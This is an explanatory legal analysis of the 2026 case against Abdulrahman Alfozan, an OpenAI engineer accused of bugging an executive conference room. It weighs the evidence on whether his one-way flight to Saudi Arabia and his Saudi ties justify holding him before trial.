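# Abdulrahman Alfozan's One-Way Flight to Saudi Arabia and the Dispute over Holding Him Before Trial

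## The arrest, the charge and the rules for holding someone before trial

The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi software engineer, on October 9, 2026, three days before he was due to fly one way to Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room at OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, where he then worked. He has not been tried and is presumed innocent.

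The dispute so far has been over whether Alfozan would return for trial if the court released him, not whether he is guilty. Lawyers call the likelihood that a released defendant will not return to court "flight risk". "Pretrial detention" means keeping an accused person in jail before trial. A magistrate judge (a federal judge who handles early steps such as bail) ordered Alfozan held in October and then ordered his release in November. Prosecutors have since asked the court to return him to custody.

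### Alfozan's background

Alfozan is 35. *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* (Forlini, 2026) gives the fullest account of his career. He came to the United States in 2011 to study computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, interned at SAP and Microsoft, spent five years at Meta, and founded a startup in Silicon Valley. He joined OpenAI in July 2025. His LinkedIn profile, as summarised in *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* (Kanchwala, 2026), also lists the University of California, Berkeley and a company called Nash.

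He has been a lawful permanent resident of the US (a green card holder) since 2020. Forlini reported that he became a partner at RAED Ventures, a Saudi venture capital firm, in 2025. Apart from the flight, a judge assessing his ties would have to weigh fifteen years of study and work in the US against a current business role in Saudi Arabia.

### What the FBI alleges

The complaint, the sworn document that opens a federal criminal case, contains the accusation and an FBI account of the evidence. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarizes it. On about September 30, OpenAI staff found a recorder in an executive conference room. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of the television. OpenAI concluded that the device had been there since about September 28 and that its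 contents were encrypted. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he was not authorized to enter it or join meetings there. Executives used the room to discuss sensitive subjects, including unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

The FBI also relies on what Alfozan allegedly typed. According to *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026), agents allege that before September 28 he used a workplace productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms, calendars and where its leaders sat. Between September 24 and 30, a chatbot account linked to his spouse allegedly sent prompts about building a continuous audio recorder, listening live and encrypting a memory card. Some of those prompts, from September 27 and 28, allegedly concerned the specific device and included its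 MAC address, an identifier that the manufacturer assigns to network hardware. The address could closely link the account to the recorder, but it would not by itself prove who typed the prompts. Prosecutors have announced no charge against his spouse.

OpenAI said it used its own AI models to study the device and identify the employee who had planted it (ABC News, *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug*, 2026). It also said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), source code or customer data. Ortutay and Marcelo (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*, reported OpenAI's view that the recorder was sophisticated and built to evade detection, and that Alfozan had planned to put others elsewhere in the office. As of October 19, prosecutors had not said why they thought he wanted the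 recordings.

News reports disagree about what happened on October 5. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) captioned a still from the security footage as Alfozan planting a hidden recorder that day. That cannot be the recorder behind the television, because OpenAI had found that one five days earlier. In the FBI's account, as Kanchwala set it out, Alfozan entered the room on October 5 and seemed to check the back of the television. ABC News likewise described the footage as allegedly showing him checking the device. Security staff also allegedly found a bag that day that he had left in a different room, containing his wallet, his identification and a second recorder much like the first.

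OpenAI estimates that the device was installed on September 28, and the October 5 footage shows a later visit. Footage of a man looking behind a television is weaker proof than footage of him plugging something into it. The second recorder, if it was his, makes an innocent explanation less plausible.

FBI agents arrested Alfozan on October 9, and OpenAI fired him the same day. The court unsealed the complaint on October 13, when he first appeared before a judge in San Francisco. He entered no plea, which is normal at that stage. Under the federal rules, a defendant in a felony case pleads at a later hearing, after a formal charging document has replaced the complaint.

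### One charge, with a five-year maximum

The US Department of Justice says prosecutors charged Alfozan with "using or endeavoring to use" a device to intercept oral communications. The phrase follows 18 U.S.C. § 2511(1)(b), part of the 1968 Wiretap Act. Under this law, an "oral communication" is speech by someone who reasonably expects that nobody is intercepting it, and to "intercept" it is to acquire its contents with a device. Prosecutors must also show a link to interstate commerce, such as use of the device on the premises of a business whose operations affect that commerce. OpenAI's headquarters would seem to qualify easily.

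Because "endeavoring" is sufficient under the law, prosecutors do not have to prove that the recorder captured any conversation, which helps when the contents are encrypted. They also do not have to prove why he did it. A person who bugs a boardroom out of curiosity about his own prospects commits the same offence as one who does it for a foreign government.

The law makes an exception for people who record conversations they take part in, or who have a participant's consent, as long as they have no criminal or otherwise wrongful purpose. The exception does not cover someone who leaves a recorder in other people's meetings without a participant's consent, which is probably why the FBI stated that Alfozan had no right to attend meetings in the room.

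The maximum sentence is five years in prison, with a possible fine. Sentences are often much shorter than a statutory maximum, especially for people with no criminal record.

Alfozan is not charged with espionage, stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government. Those are separate crimes with heavier penalties. Stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government carries up to fifteen years, while ordinary trade-secret theft and acting as a foreign government's agent without notifying the attorney general each carry up to ten. In the announcement of the arrest, the US attorney in San Francisco, Craig Missakian, went well beyond the charge, speaking of prosecuting "those who seek to steal our technology". William Pernik, then Alfozan's lawyer, told Forlini that his client was accused only under "a general federal recording statute", and Forlini added that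 neither the FBI nor OpenAI had found evidence of a leak.

Prosecutors wrote in their October filing that Alfozan could face "additional serious charges", according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). A five-year maximum sentence gives a defendant less reason to flee while on bail than a fifteen-year one, but a defendant who expects more serious charges may flee before they are filed.

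### When prosecutors can ask for detention

The Bail Reform Act of 1984 governs release and detention before trial in federal cases. Under its central provision, 18 U.S.C. § 3142, a judge must release a defendant on a simple promise to return, or on an unsecured bond, unless the judge finds that this would not "reasonably assure" the person's appearance or would endanger somebody. In that case the judge considers conditions of release, and can order detention only if no condition or combination of conditions would be enough. When the Supreme Court upheld the Act in *United States v. Salerno* (1987), it described liberty as the norm and detention before trial as a carefully limited exception.

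Prosecutors can ask for a detention hearing only on the grounds in section 3142(f), which has two lists. The first covers crimes of violence, offences that carry life imprisonment or death, major drug crimes, certain terrorism offences, felonies that involve a firearm or a child victim, and felonies by people with serious earlier convictions. Secretly recording a meeting is not on that list. The second covers a serious risk that the defendant will flee, obstruct justice, or threaten a witness or juror. The government's case for detaining Alfozan has depended on the risk of flight.

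For some serious charges, the Act also creates a presumption in favour of detention, which the defendant has to rebut. A charge under Section 2511 does not trigger this presumption, so the burden of persuasion stays with the government.

The hearing normally takes place at the first appearance, but either side can ask for more time. Without good cause, the government can delay it by no more than three working days and the defendant by no more than five. Alfozan's hearing came four working days after his first appearance. The defendant has a right to a lawyer, to testify and to call witnesses. The ordinary rules of evidence do not apply, and lawyers often describe what their evidence would show instead of presenting it, so a judge may rule on bail based on claims that no witness has been cross-examined about.

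### Flight and danger need different proof

A judge who detains someone as dangerous needs "clear and convincing" evidence, a demanding standard that Congress wrote into the Act. Congress set no standard for flight. The federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind judges in San Francisco, filled the gap in *United States v. Motamedi* (1985). It settled on a preponderance of the evidence, which roughly means more likely than not. (The court's phrase was "clear preponderance", and judges have not made much of the adjective.)

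Under that standard, the government has to show that, more likely than not, no set of conditions would reasonably assure the defendant's return. It does not have to show that he would probably flee. On a plain reading of the Act, a judge who thought a man had a one-in-four chance of leaving the country could detain him if no ankle monitor or bond would lower that chance much. Judges do not put numbers on these risks, and careful judges can differ on how much risk is compatible with "reasonably assure."

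In *United States v. Orta* (1985), the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for a group of midwestern states, held that a judge is wrong to read "reasonably assure" as "guarantee". Almost anyone with a passport and some money could in theory flee, so a rule that demanded certainty would keep them all in jail.

ABC News reported that prosecutors described Alfozan's conduct as a possible "danger" to national security. But in *United States v. Twine* (2003), the Ninth Circuit ruled that the Act does not allow detention for dangerousness alone when the charge is outside the list of serious case types. Under that ruling, the government cannot hold Alfozan on the present charge merely because he might do harm. It must show that he is a flight risk or that there is a serious risk of obstruction.

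### What the judge weighs

Section 3142(g) lists what a judge must consider:

- the nature and circumstances of the offence
- the weight of the evidence
- the defendant's history and characteristics, including family ties, employment, financial resources, length of residence, ties to the community, criminal record and record of turning up in court
- the seriousness of any danger that release would pose

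Congress gave no formula for combining these factors, and several can count for or against release. Money can secure a large bond, but it can also pay for a life abroad. Family ties can give a defendant a reason to stay or to leave, depending on whether the family lives in the same city or overseas.

The Ninth Circuit held in *Motamedi* that the weight of the evidence is the least important factor in deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial, because a bail hearing is not a trial. Strong evidence matters because a defendant who expects to be convicted has more reason to flee, but a judge who jails someone because he looks guilty is punishing him before he has been convicted. This limits how much the camera footage and the chatbot prompts can help the government at this stage.

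If a promise to appear is not enough, the judge must choose the least restrictive conditions that would be sufficient. Under the Act, these include supervision by a responsible person, limits on travel and on where the defendant lives, a curfew, regular reporting and a bond. A bond is a promise to pay a set sum if the defendant fails to appear. A surety is a person who guarantees part of that sum and owes it if the defendant flees. The judge may add any other reasonably necessary condition, and electronic monitoring is a common one. The judge may not keep a defendant in jail by requiring a sum he cannot pay.

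If prosecutors ask, the judge must inquire into the source of any property the defendant puts up for a bond, and must refuse it if, because of its source, it would not reasonably assure his appearance. A bond works because the defendant, or someone he cares about, would feel the loss if he fled, so it would not deter him if a wealthy third party would quietly repay the money.

### How much foreign nationality counts

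Citizenship is not on the list of factors. It appears in section 3142 only in a separate provision that lets a judge hold certain defendants for up to ten working days so that immigration officials, among others, can take custody of them. That provision covers people who are neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents, so it does not apply to Alfozan. Nationality comes into his case indirectly, through family ties, property and where he could go.

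*Motamedi* is the leading Ninth Circuit decision on the point, and its facts are similar to Alfozan's. The defendant was an Iranian citizen who had lived in the United States for years and had family there. Prosecutors accused him of exporting military equipment to Iran without licences, and the district court jailed him as a flight risk. The Ninth Circuit reversed. It accepted that a judge may consider foreign citizenship, but held that citizenship alone did not justify detention, given his ties to the country. It added that judges should deny release only in rare circumstances and should resolve doubts in the defendant's favour.

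The decision rules out inferring that a defendant will flee merely because he is a foreigner, but it leaves detention possible where there is specific evidence that he has the means, the help or the wish to leave. Alfozan's Saudi passport alone should therefore count for little. The case for detaining him depends on what else the government can show about his plans and about who might assist him.

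### Who can change the decision

A judge can reopen a bail hearing before trial if the party asking has material information it did not have at the first hearing. Either side can also ask a district judge, who ranks above a magistrate judge, to review a magistrate judge's bail order. In the Ninth Circuit, under *United States v. Koenig* (1990), the district judge considers the evidence afresh and owes the first ruling no deference.

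Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) called Alex Tse a district judge. He is a magistrate judge, as KQED reported, so neither of his two orders was the trial court's final decision.

### The steps so far

All dates are in 2026.

- October 9: FBI agents arrest Alfozan, and OpenAI fires him.
- October 13: The court unseals the complaint, and Alfozan makes his first appearance.
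- October 18: Prosecutors file their detention memo, which asks the court to keep him in custody.
- October 19: Tse finds a "significant" risk that he would not appear, as Al-Monitor reported, and orders him held without bail.
- The week before November 24: David Rizk, now representing Alfozan, files a new motion for release, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relied on CNBC's reporting.
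- November 24: Tse grants the motion and sets a $1 million bond.
- November 25: Prosecutors move to revoke the release.
- December 3: The date that KQED gave for the hearing on the government's motion, at 1 p.m. in San Francisco.

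## The one-way ticket and the lawyer's first reply

Alfozan, his wife and their small child held one-way tickets from San Francisco to Saudi Arabia for Monday, October 12. According to Forlini, the FBI suggested in the complaint that he might be planning to use the trip to "flee" the United States.

Prosecutors had already cited the tickets on October 8, the day before the arrest, when they asked the court to seal the arrest warrant and other papers, according to Сизов [Sizov] (2026), in *Заарештований інженер OpenAI вимагає заставу та заперечує план втечі*, a Ukrainian account of the court filings. They told the court that the family would be travelling by way of Istanbul, and argued that Alfozan had the means to leave and would have a reason to go sooner if he heard about the case. Prosecutors often ask for sealing before an arrest, so the request adds little against him, but it helps explain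 the timing. October 9 was a Friday, the flight was on the Monday, and the FBI could not have arrested him once he had landed in Saudi Arabia.

Prosecutors said in their October memo that Alfozan had been "mere days" from absconding, Ortutay and Marcelo reported. He was three days from a flight when he was arrested, but the FBI chose the arrest date, very probably because of the flight. The gap would have been just as short if the family had been taking a two-week trip.

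Some early coverage made the purchase look more hurried than it was. *Ex-OpenAI engineer charged with planting recording device had one-way flight booked* (2026), from the local Georgia radio station WRGA, carried a summary saying that he had the flight "booked days before federal custody". A reader could easily take this to mean that he bought the ticket a few days before his arrest, which would look like panic. The defence later said he had bought it almost four weeks before his arrest. On October 14, Forlini wrote that the booking date and the reason for the trip were still unknown.

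### Pernik's reply of October 14

William Pernik, then Alfozan's lawyer, spoke to Forlini the day after the court unsealed the complaint. He said his information was still "limited" and that he would respond more fully in court. Some of what he said answers the suggestion that Alfozan was about to flee. The rest helps the defense only on whether Alfozan planted the recorder, which a judge does not decide at a bail hearing.

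Pernik's claim that the flight was "prepaid" addressed flight risk, but only weakly, because nearly everyone pays for an airline ticket before boarding. Forlini also used the word "pre-booked", which is probably closer to what Pernik meant, namely that the family had arranged the trip before the trouble began. Without a booking date, though, the claim ruled out little more than a last-minute ticket purchase at the airport.

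He also said that the search and arrest had surprised his client. If true, that is a better answer to the suggestion of flight, because Alfozan could not have been fleeing the FBI without knowing it was after him. But the claim probably came from Alfozan, and prosecutors seal a warrant to keep the arrest a surprise, whether or not the person is guilty.

The FBI's account of October 5 does not fit well with Pernik's. If Alfozan did look behind the television that day, and if OpenAI had already taken the recorder away, he had four days' warning by October 9. He does not seem to have acted on it, since he was still in the country on the 9th, with a flight on Monday the 12th. This fits Pernik's version better than the FBI's, although Alfozan may have thought it safer to wait for his flight than to draw attention by leaving early.

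Pernik also said the allegations "appear wholly out of character for this gentleman", who was "passionate about technology" and proud to work at OpenAI. These claims are almost entirely about whether he is guilty, but character matters at a bail hearing mainly as a sign of whether he would keep a promise to a court. The defence later backed up the claim with support from 54 people, Сизов reported, among them a doctor, engineers, startup founders, former flatmates and friends of more than ten years. Friends are not well placed to know whether someone bugged a conference room, but their support is better evidence that he has a life in the United States, which bears on whether he would stay.

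Pernik answers the suspicion of spying by describing the charge as falling under "a general federal recording statute." This is no defence to the charge, since a person can be guilty under a general law as easily as under a narrow one. It is relevant to the risk that Alfozan will flee only because the maximum sentence is five years, and only as long as prosecutors add no heavier charge.

Finally, Pernik asked the public to "refrain from jumping to conclusions" based on the allegation or his client's national origin. He said that origin had become the focus of attention despite the many years Alfozan had spent living, studying and raising a family in the US. Forlini noted that the FBI had highlighted Alfozan's nationality when it announced the arrest. On the same day, Combs (2026) reported a similar remark by Pernik in *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect 'came to the US with a dream'*.

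This request concerns how to weigh the evidence on both guilt and flight. It is plainly right about guilt, because being Saudi is no evidence of having hidden a recorder. On flight, it is mostly right as a matter of law, given what the Ninth Circuit said in *Motamedi* about foreign citizenship, but less complete as a matter of fact. Alfozan's nationality makes the destination more ordinary, since a Saudi father taking a new baby to Saudi Arabia needs no special explanation. It also means he could stay there as long as he liked, which an American colleague on the same plane could not.

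### The defence filing two days later

Late on Friday, October 16, Alfozan's lawyers asked the court to release him on bail. They wrote that he had bought the tickets on September 13, seventeen days before OpenAI found the device and twenty-six days before his arrest, when there was no investigation for him to flee. They argued that this timing disproved the government's theory.

According to Сизов, Alfozan's lawyers said that he had for years bought a one-way ticket first and the return later, because urgent meetings for his work in technology often forced him to come back early. They said that this cost him less than changing a flight at the last minute, and that he had travelled to Saudi Arabia and back twenty times in the past five years. They attributed the choice of October 12 to his wife's immigration status. Ortutay and Marcelo reported that, according to the defence, the couple planned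 to spend about two months of paternity leave in Saudi Arabia after the birth of their son, who is a US citizen.

In Ortutay and Marcelo's account, prosecutors replied that a Saudi military official had bought new tickets for the wife and son after the arrest, but did not dispute the September date.

### What to ask about a one-way ticket

The type of ticket is weak evidence that someone is fleeing, since people buy one-way tickets for ordinary reasons and people on the run sometimes buy returns. Two earlier cases from the same federal district, both involving engineers who had worked at Apple, illustrate this. In June 2018 FBI agents searched Weibao Wang's home and questioned him. He told them he had no plans to travel, but prosecutors say he then bought a one-way ticket to China and left the same day. The following month agents arrested Xiaolang Zhang at San Jose airport, on his way to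 China with a return ticket he had bought at the last minute, after the FBI had questioned him. Zhang later pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets.

Anyone trying to judge a ticket like Alfozan's would do better to ask:

- When did he buy it, and what did he know by then?
- Who paid?
- Could he change it, and did he?
- What explains the date, and the lack of a return?
- What was he leaving behind?

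### When he bought it

If the purchase was made on September 13, the events happened in this order. The dates for the recorder come from OpenAI and the FBI, and Alfozan has not accepted them.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days from purchase |
|---|---|---|
| About August 28, or earlier | Alleged planning begins | At least 16 before |
| September 13 | Alfozan buys the tickets | 0 |
| September 24 | First of the alleged prompts about building a recorder | 11 after |
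| September 28 | Someone plants the recorder, by OpenAI's estimate | 15 after |
| September 30 | OpenAI finds it | 17 after |
| October 5 | Alfozan allegedly checks behind the television | 22 after |
| October 9 | The FBI arrests him | 26 after |
| October 12 | Date of the flight | 29 after |

Alfozan bought the ticket seventeen days before OpenAI discovered the device and, by its estimate, fifteen days before the device was planted, so he cannot have been reacting to either event. The defence is right about this, and the simplest version of the government's story, that he bought a ticket home because OpenAI had found the device, is wrong.

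The defence's further argument, that there was no investigation to flee, is weaker because someone planning a crime can foresee that he may want to be elsewhere afterwards. According to Forlini's summary of the complaint, Alfozan allegedly spent more than a month planning on ChatGPT and an internal AI tool before he planted the device. A month before September 28 is August 28, so the planning would have begun by about then. If that is correct, he bought the tickets at least sixteen days into the planning, and they could have been part of the plan.

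How seriously to take this possibility depends on what he was doing by September 13. The alleged prompts about building a recorder all came after he bought the ticket. The alleged planning before then probably consisted mostly of his questions to the workplace tool about OpenAI's offices and leaders. Those questions look like reconnaissance when read with the later prompts, though an employee might ask some of them in any week. The booking would look worse if prosecutors could show that he was asking about the executive conference room in August.

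A guilty man might also have planted the recorder shortly before the flight without meaning to flee. Alfozan was about to be away from the office for two months, so if he wanted to record the executives, he would have had to plant the recorder before leaving or wait until he got back. A two-week gap between the planting and the flight is therefore about what one would expect whether he planned to disappear or to be back at his desk in December. Even very strong evidence that he planted the recorder would not show that he meant to stay in Saudi Arabia.

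### Who paid, and whether he could change it

The defence says Alfozan bought the October 12 tickets himself. If someone else had paid, that would show he had help leaving, and perhaps that someone wanted him to leave. A ticket he paid for is consistent with any of the explanations. The tickets a Saudi official allegedly bought for his family in October are evidence about who might help him now, but weak evidence of what he intended in September.

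A changeable ticket matters mainly for what the traveller does with it after learning that he is in trouble. Moving the flight to an earlier date is strong evidence against him, while keeping the original date counts somewhat in his favour. In Alfozan's case the relevant days are October 5 to 9, when by the FBI's account he may have had reason to think that OpenAI had found the recorder. Prosecutors said that the new tickets let his wife and son leave sooner than the October 12 flight he had originally booked, so the family's plans apparently had not changed when agents arrested him.

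The airline's conditions would not have been much of an obstacle for someone with his savings, since he could have abandoned the first ticket and bought another for that evening. If he did know, this makes it more telling that he stayed. It also makes it a weak defence to argue that a fixed ticket tied him to a date.

### Why October 12

The defence explains the date by saying that Alfozan's wife could not lawfully stay in the country beyond it. Sizov reported that her work permission had expired and that immigration rules allowed her to remain only until October 12. US rules give several groups of foreign workers and recent graduates a grace period, usually of up to sixty days, to leave or apply for another status. If hers lasted the full sixty days, it began around August 13, a month before Alfozan bought the tickets.

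This is the strongest part of the defence's account because it is easy to check against the government's own immigration records, which should contain the date. The flight was also on the last day she could stay, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the date had been chosen for an escape.

But the deadline applied only to his wife. Alfozan was a lawful permanent resident and could have followed later, and according to the defence his leave did not begin until October 19, a week after the flight. There are ordinary explanations for flying a week early. Most fathers would not want their wife to make a long journey alone with a baby, and he may have had holiday to use or have arranged to work remotely. OpenAI's records of what leave he requested, and when, would help establish why he flew before his leave began.

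The deadline is also compatible with less innocent plans. If his wife had lost the right to work and was about to lose the right to stay, the family had a motive for moving to Saudi Arabia permanently. And if Alfozan was planning to bug the conference room and then leave, his wife's deadline would have been a natural date to choose. The immigration records can confirm that there was a real reason to travel on October 12, but not that it was the only reason.

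Ortutay and Marcelo reported that his wife still has a visitor visa that expires in 2033. She could have had to leave in October and still have been free to return as a visitor, because a US visa allows its holder to travel to the border and ask to come in, while the length of each stay is decided separately.

### Why there was no return ticket

Her deadline explains why the family would fly out on October 12, but not the lack of a return ticket. To explain that, the defence relies on Alfozan's habits, and the strength of this evidence can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

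A one-way ticket is evidence that a traveller plans to stay away only to the extent that people with such a plan buy one-way tickets more often than other travellers do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 percent of people who plan to stay abroad buy one-way tickets, while the rest buy returns to hide their plan, and that 10 percent of ordinary travellers on long trips buy one-way tickets. The ticket would then multiply the odds of a plan to stay away by nine, which would raise a 5 percent suspicion to about 32 percent.

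If this particular traveller starts eight in ten of his ordinary trips with a one-way ticket, the odds go up by a factor of only nine-eighths, and a 5 percent suspicion becomes a little under 6 percent. So if the defence is right about his habit, the one-way ticket adds almost nothing to the suspicion, even though it attracted more attention than any other feature of the booking.

Twenty trips in five years should be enough to test the claim. Airline receipts or card statements would show how many of them began with a one-way ticket and how long he waited before buying the return. The trips that resemble this one matter most. A habit that grew out of urgent work meetings makes good sense for a man travelling alone for ten days, but less for a family of three going away for two months during a leave, when he would presumably have had fewer meetings to rush back for. If he had booked earlier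 trips with his wife the same way, the explanation would be much stronger.

The claimed saving is plausible but depends on the route. Airlines often charge more for two long-haul one-way tickets than for a return, so a traveller who usually keeps to his dates would lose money by buying this way. The habit saves money only for someone whose plans change a lot, as the defence says Alfozan's do.

He also came back from all twenty trips. This is good evidence that travelling to Saudi Arabia was normal for him. It is weaker evidence about what he would do on bail because, as far as anyone has reported, he was not facing a federal charge in San Francisco during any of those trips.

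Even a firm intention not to come back would not amount to fleeing. Families may move home after a birth or when a spouse's permission to work runs out, for reasons unrelated to the police. The distinction matters less for the bail decision, because a judge who decided that Alfozan had been quietly emigrating, even without thinking that he had tried to escape justice, would have to conclude that his ties to the United States were weaker than his lawyers claimed.

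### What he was leaving behind

Someone who is leaving for good tends to give notice on his home, sell his car, move his savings and resign. If he does these things before a supposed holiday, they are usually better evidence than a one-way ticket that he doesn't plan to return.

In the defence's account, Alfozan had a job to return to and about $1 million in a US investment account, which his lawyers later offered towards a bond. He also had an interview for US citizenship in November, according to the defence filings that Ortutay and Marcelo described. Prosecutors said he had at least two bank accounts in Saudi Arabia, which is not surprising for someone who flies there four times a year. They also alleged that he had told a contact in Saudi Arabia that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested, meaning until he fully owned it. That suggests he was thinking about leaving eventually,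 but also that he did not mean this trip to be the end of his job, unless the stock was due to vest before October 12.

The citizenship interview is stronger evidence that Alfozan planned to return than his paid leave or his investment account. A person can take paid leave and never come back, and can manage an investment account from anywhere. But an applicant who misses the interview without a good reason, and does not contact the immigration service within thirty days, risks having the application treated as abandoned. It would be strange to give up that application after fifteen years in the country. As a citizen, Alfozan could also have sponsored his wife for permanent residence without waiting for a place under the annual limits, which would have solved the problem that was forcing her to leave.

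But the November interview fell during the two months the family planned to spend in Saudi Arabia from October 12, so Alfozan would have had to fly back mid-trip or ask for a new date. The date on the interview notice would show whether he could have known about it when he bought the tickets. If he did know, an open return makes sense, because he would have expected to travel separately from his family. If the notice came after September 13, it cannot explain how he booked, though it would still have given him a reason to come back.

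Since then, the arrest has removed much of what he had to come back for. OpenAI has fired him, and immigration officials would be unlikely to approve him for citizenship while a felony charge is pending. His job and citizenship application are still good evidence that when he bought the tickets in September, he expected to return, but they are much weaker reasons for him to stay now.

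## The prosecutors' fuller case that he would flee

Prosecutors filed their detention memo on Sunday, October 18, the night before the bail hearing. The one-way ticket was now a small part of their argument. In a passage that Ortutay and Marcelo quoted, prosecutors wrote that Alfozan had "little incentive to remain in the United States to see this case through". They said he also had ample money and apparently "considerable support from a foreign government".

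Prosecutors claimed both that Alfozan wanted to live in Saudi Arabia and that he could get there and stay out of an American court's reach. Evidence for the first claim is often poor evidence for the second. A Saudi bank account makes it easier to live in Riyadh but doesn't show when its owner plans to go, and a defendant who wants to go home may have no way to get past an ankle monitor. Judges can do much to limit a defendant's ability to flee, by taking his passport or tying up his savings, but they can do little about his desire to leave except make leaving expensive.

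### The royal's messages

Prosecutors wrote that throughout 2025 and 2026 Alfozan was "in frequent communication via WhatsApp" with a member of the Saudi royal family, whom they did not name. The royal told him about an AI initiative starting in Saudi Arabia, tried repeatedly to recruit him for it and asked when he planned to leave OpenAI, according to ABC News. In May 2026 the royal wrote, "Saudi needs you more then the US!" Alfozan answered "100", slang for full agreement, and prosecutors took it that way.

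The prosecutors are probably right about what "100" means. But Alfozan was agreeing with a compliment, and few people would dispute one from a royal. He did not write that he would come, and if the royal had to keep asking, he presumably had not accepted. The exchange is decent evidence that he liked the idea of working for his own country, but it does little to show that he planned to go by any particular date.

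He was more concrete about when he would leave OpenAI, saying he would not go until his stock had vested. Before the arrest this counted in his favour, because it gave him a reason to return to work after the trip. It stopped counting in his favour on October 9, when OpenAI fired him. Companies generally cancel unvested stock when they fire someone, so the firing very likely removed the one thing that, by the prosecutors' account, was keeping him from accepting the royal's offer.

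Prosecutors dated the most recent contact to October 5, the same day that, in the FBI's account, Alfozan looked behind the television. On its own, the shared date is weak evidence that he was reporting to somebody, because two people who message each other on two days a week have a better than one-in-four chance of doing so on any given day. In the passage that ABC News printed, prosecutors did not give the content of the contact, so it is unclear whether it concerned the conference room, which would transform the case, or something irrelevant to the case, such as the new baby.

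Pernik's general answer was that OpenAI had encouraged Alfozan's involvement with Saudi Arabia. OpenAI's emails should show whether that is true. It is plausible, since the company has sought partners in the Gulf and in 2025 announced a large data centre project in Abu Dhabi. But it explains Alfozan's contacts in Riyadh better than his discussions about leaving for a project there, which an employer would not usually encourage.

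### Plans for a life in Riyadh

Investigators also found a note called "Riyadh tasks", ABC News reported. Alfozan had allegedly listed tasks such as finding an apartment and a job for his wife and getting a Saudi passport for his son. The last edit was on September 13, the day he bought the tickets, according to the defence.

Two of those tasks would suit a long visit. A family with a baby might well want an apartment for two months, and a Saudi father would ordinarily get his son a Saudi passport wherever they lived. The job search is harder to explain, because people do not usually look for work for a spouse who will leave again in December.

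*Ex-OpenAI employee accused of planting device appears to have Saudi backing* (Goudsward and Soni, 2026) reported that, according to prosecutors, Alfozan's wife also told investigators that she and their son planned to move to Saudi Arabia permanently and that he eventually intended to join them. This is the best evidence of intention in the memo, because it came from someone who knew the family's plans and had no obvious wish to hurt him. But prosecutors were summarising a conversation, and the statement's weight depends heavily on whether she said "permanently" herself or agreed to an investigator's word.

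The defence said that Alfozan's wife had to leave the country to renew an American student visa, had just obtained a visitor visa instead, and planned to be back in California as early as October 20, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED. This account conflicts less with the prosecutors' than it seems to, because a visitor can usually stay for no more than six months at a time. She could have moved to Riyadh for good and still planned to fly back to be near her husband while his case went on.

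Prosecutors also cited smaller things. Alfozan had applied to a leadership program in Riyadh, kept a folder named "Saudi Gov Docs" and run searches about a Saudi ministry. How much the application matters depends on the program. Some such programs meet for a few days every couple of months, and Alfozan, who already flew to Saudi Arabia four times a year, could have attended one while living in San Francisco. A full-time program would have meant giving up his job. The folder's name doesn't show what was in it. Any Saudi citizen has government documents, and a new father who needs a passport for his son will soon have more. Internal ministry papers would be more significant. The searches could reflect a job hunt, a visa problem or curiosity, and on their own deserve very little weight.

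Alfozan spoke openly about his interest in Saudi Arabia. Goudsward and Soni found an Arabic-language interview he gave to the Identity Capital podcast in September, in which he talked about his regular visits to the kingdom and the startups he advised there. He also said that a meeting at a 2016 gathering of young Saudi tech workers in Silicon Valley had persuaded him to learn at a top technology company first and bring the skills home later. While at Facebook, he and other Saudis set up a consulting initiative that connected Saudi organisations with experts in fields such as machine learning. The interview suggests that he was not hiding a plan to emigrate, but also that he does have one, or at least had one ten years ago.

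His pending application for US citizenship is weaker evidence against such a plan than it seems. A green card holder who moves abroad risks losing his status, but a citizen, even a new one, does not. Someone who expected to spend years in Riyadh therefore had a good reason to become a citizen before he went. The November interview is much better evidence that he meant to come back that autumn than that he meant to stay in the United States.

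A move in stages would fit most of these facts. His wife, who had to leave anyway, would settle in Riyadh with the baby. He would spend his leave there, return to San Francisco for his interview and his stock, and join them once the stock had vested. If that was the plan, he was not fleeing on October 12, and the prosecutors' best evidence that he meant to leave the country is also evidence that he meant to return from that trip before leaving for good.

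The plan would still help the government argue that Alfozan would flee, whether or not he was guilty, because he would lose less by running than a defendant whose whole life is in San Francisco. He would be bringing forward a move he already wanted to make, to a city where his family was waiting and a royal had been offering him work.

### The flight on October 10

Alfozan's wife and son left the United States on October 10, the day after his arrest. Early reports about who paid for their trip are confusing because there were three sets of tickets.

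| Flight date | Who bought the tickets | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 10 | A Saudi military official, according to prosecutors; a brother-in-law using his own money, according to the defence | Alfozan's wife and son flew |
| October 11 | The Saudi government, according to prosecutors | Cancelled |
| October 12 | Alfozan, according to the defence | The FBI had arrested him |

The official and the brother-in-law appear to be the same man. According to Bot Mutiny's account of WIRED's report, lawyers for both sides agreed by the time of the hearing that her sister's husband, who works for the Saudi navy, had booked the flight she took. Nas Yasin, another of Alfozan's lawyers, said he had done so in a personal capacity. The two sides still dispute whether he was acting as a relative or on behalf of the state.

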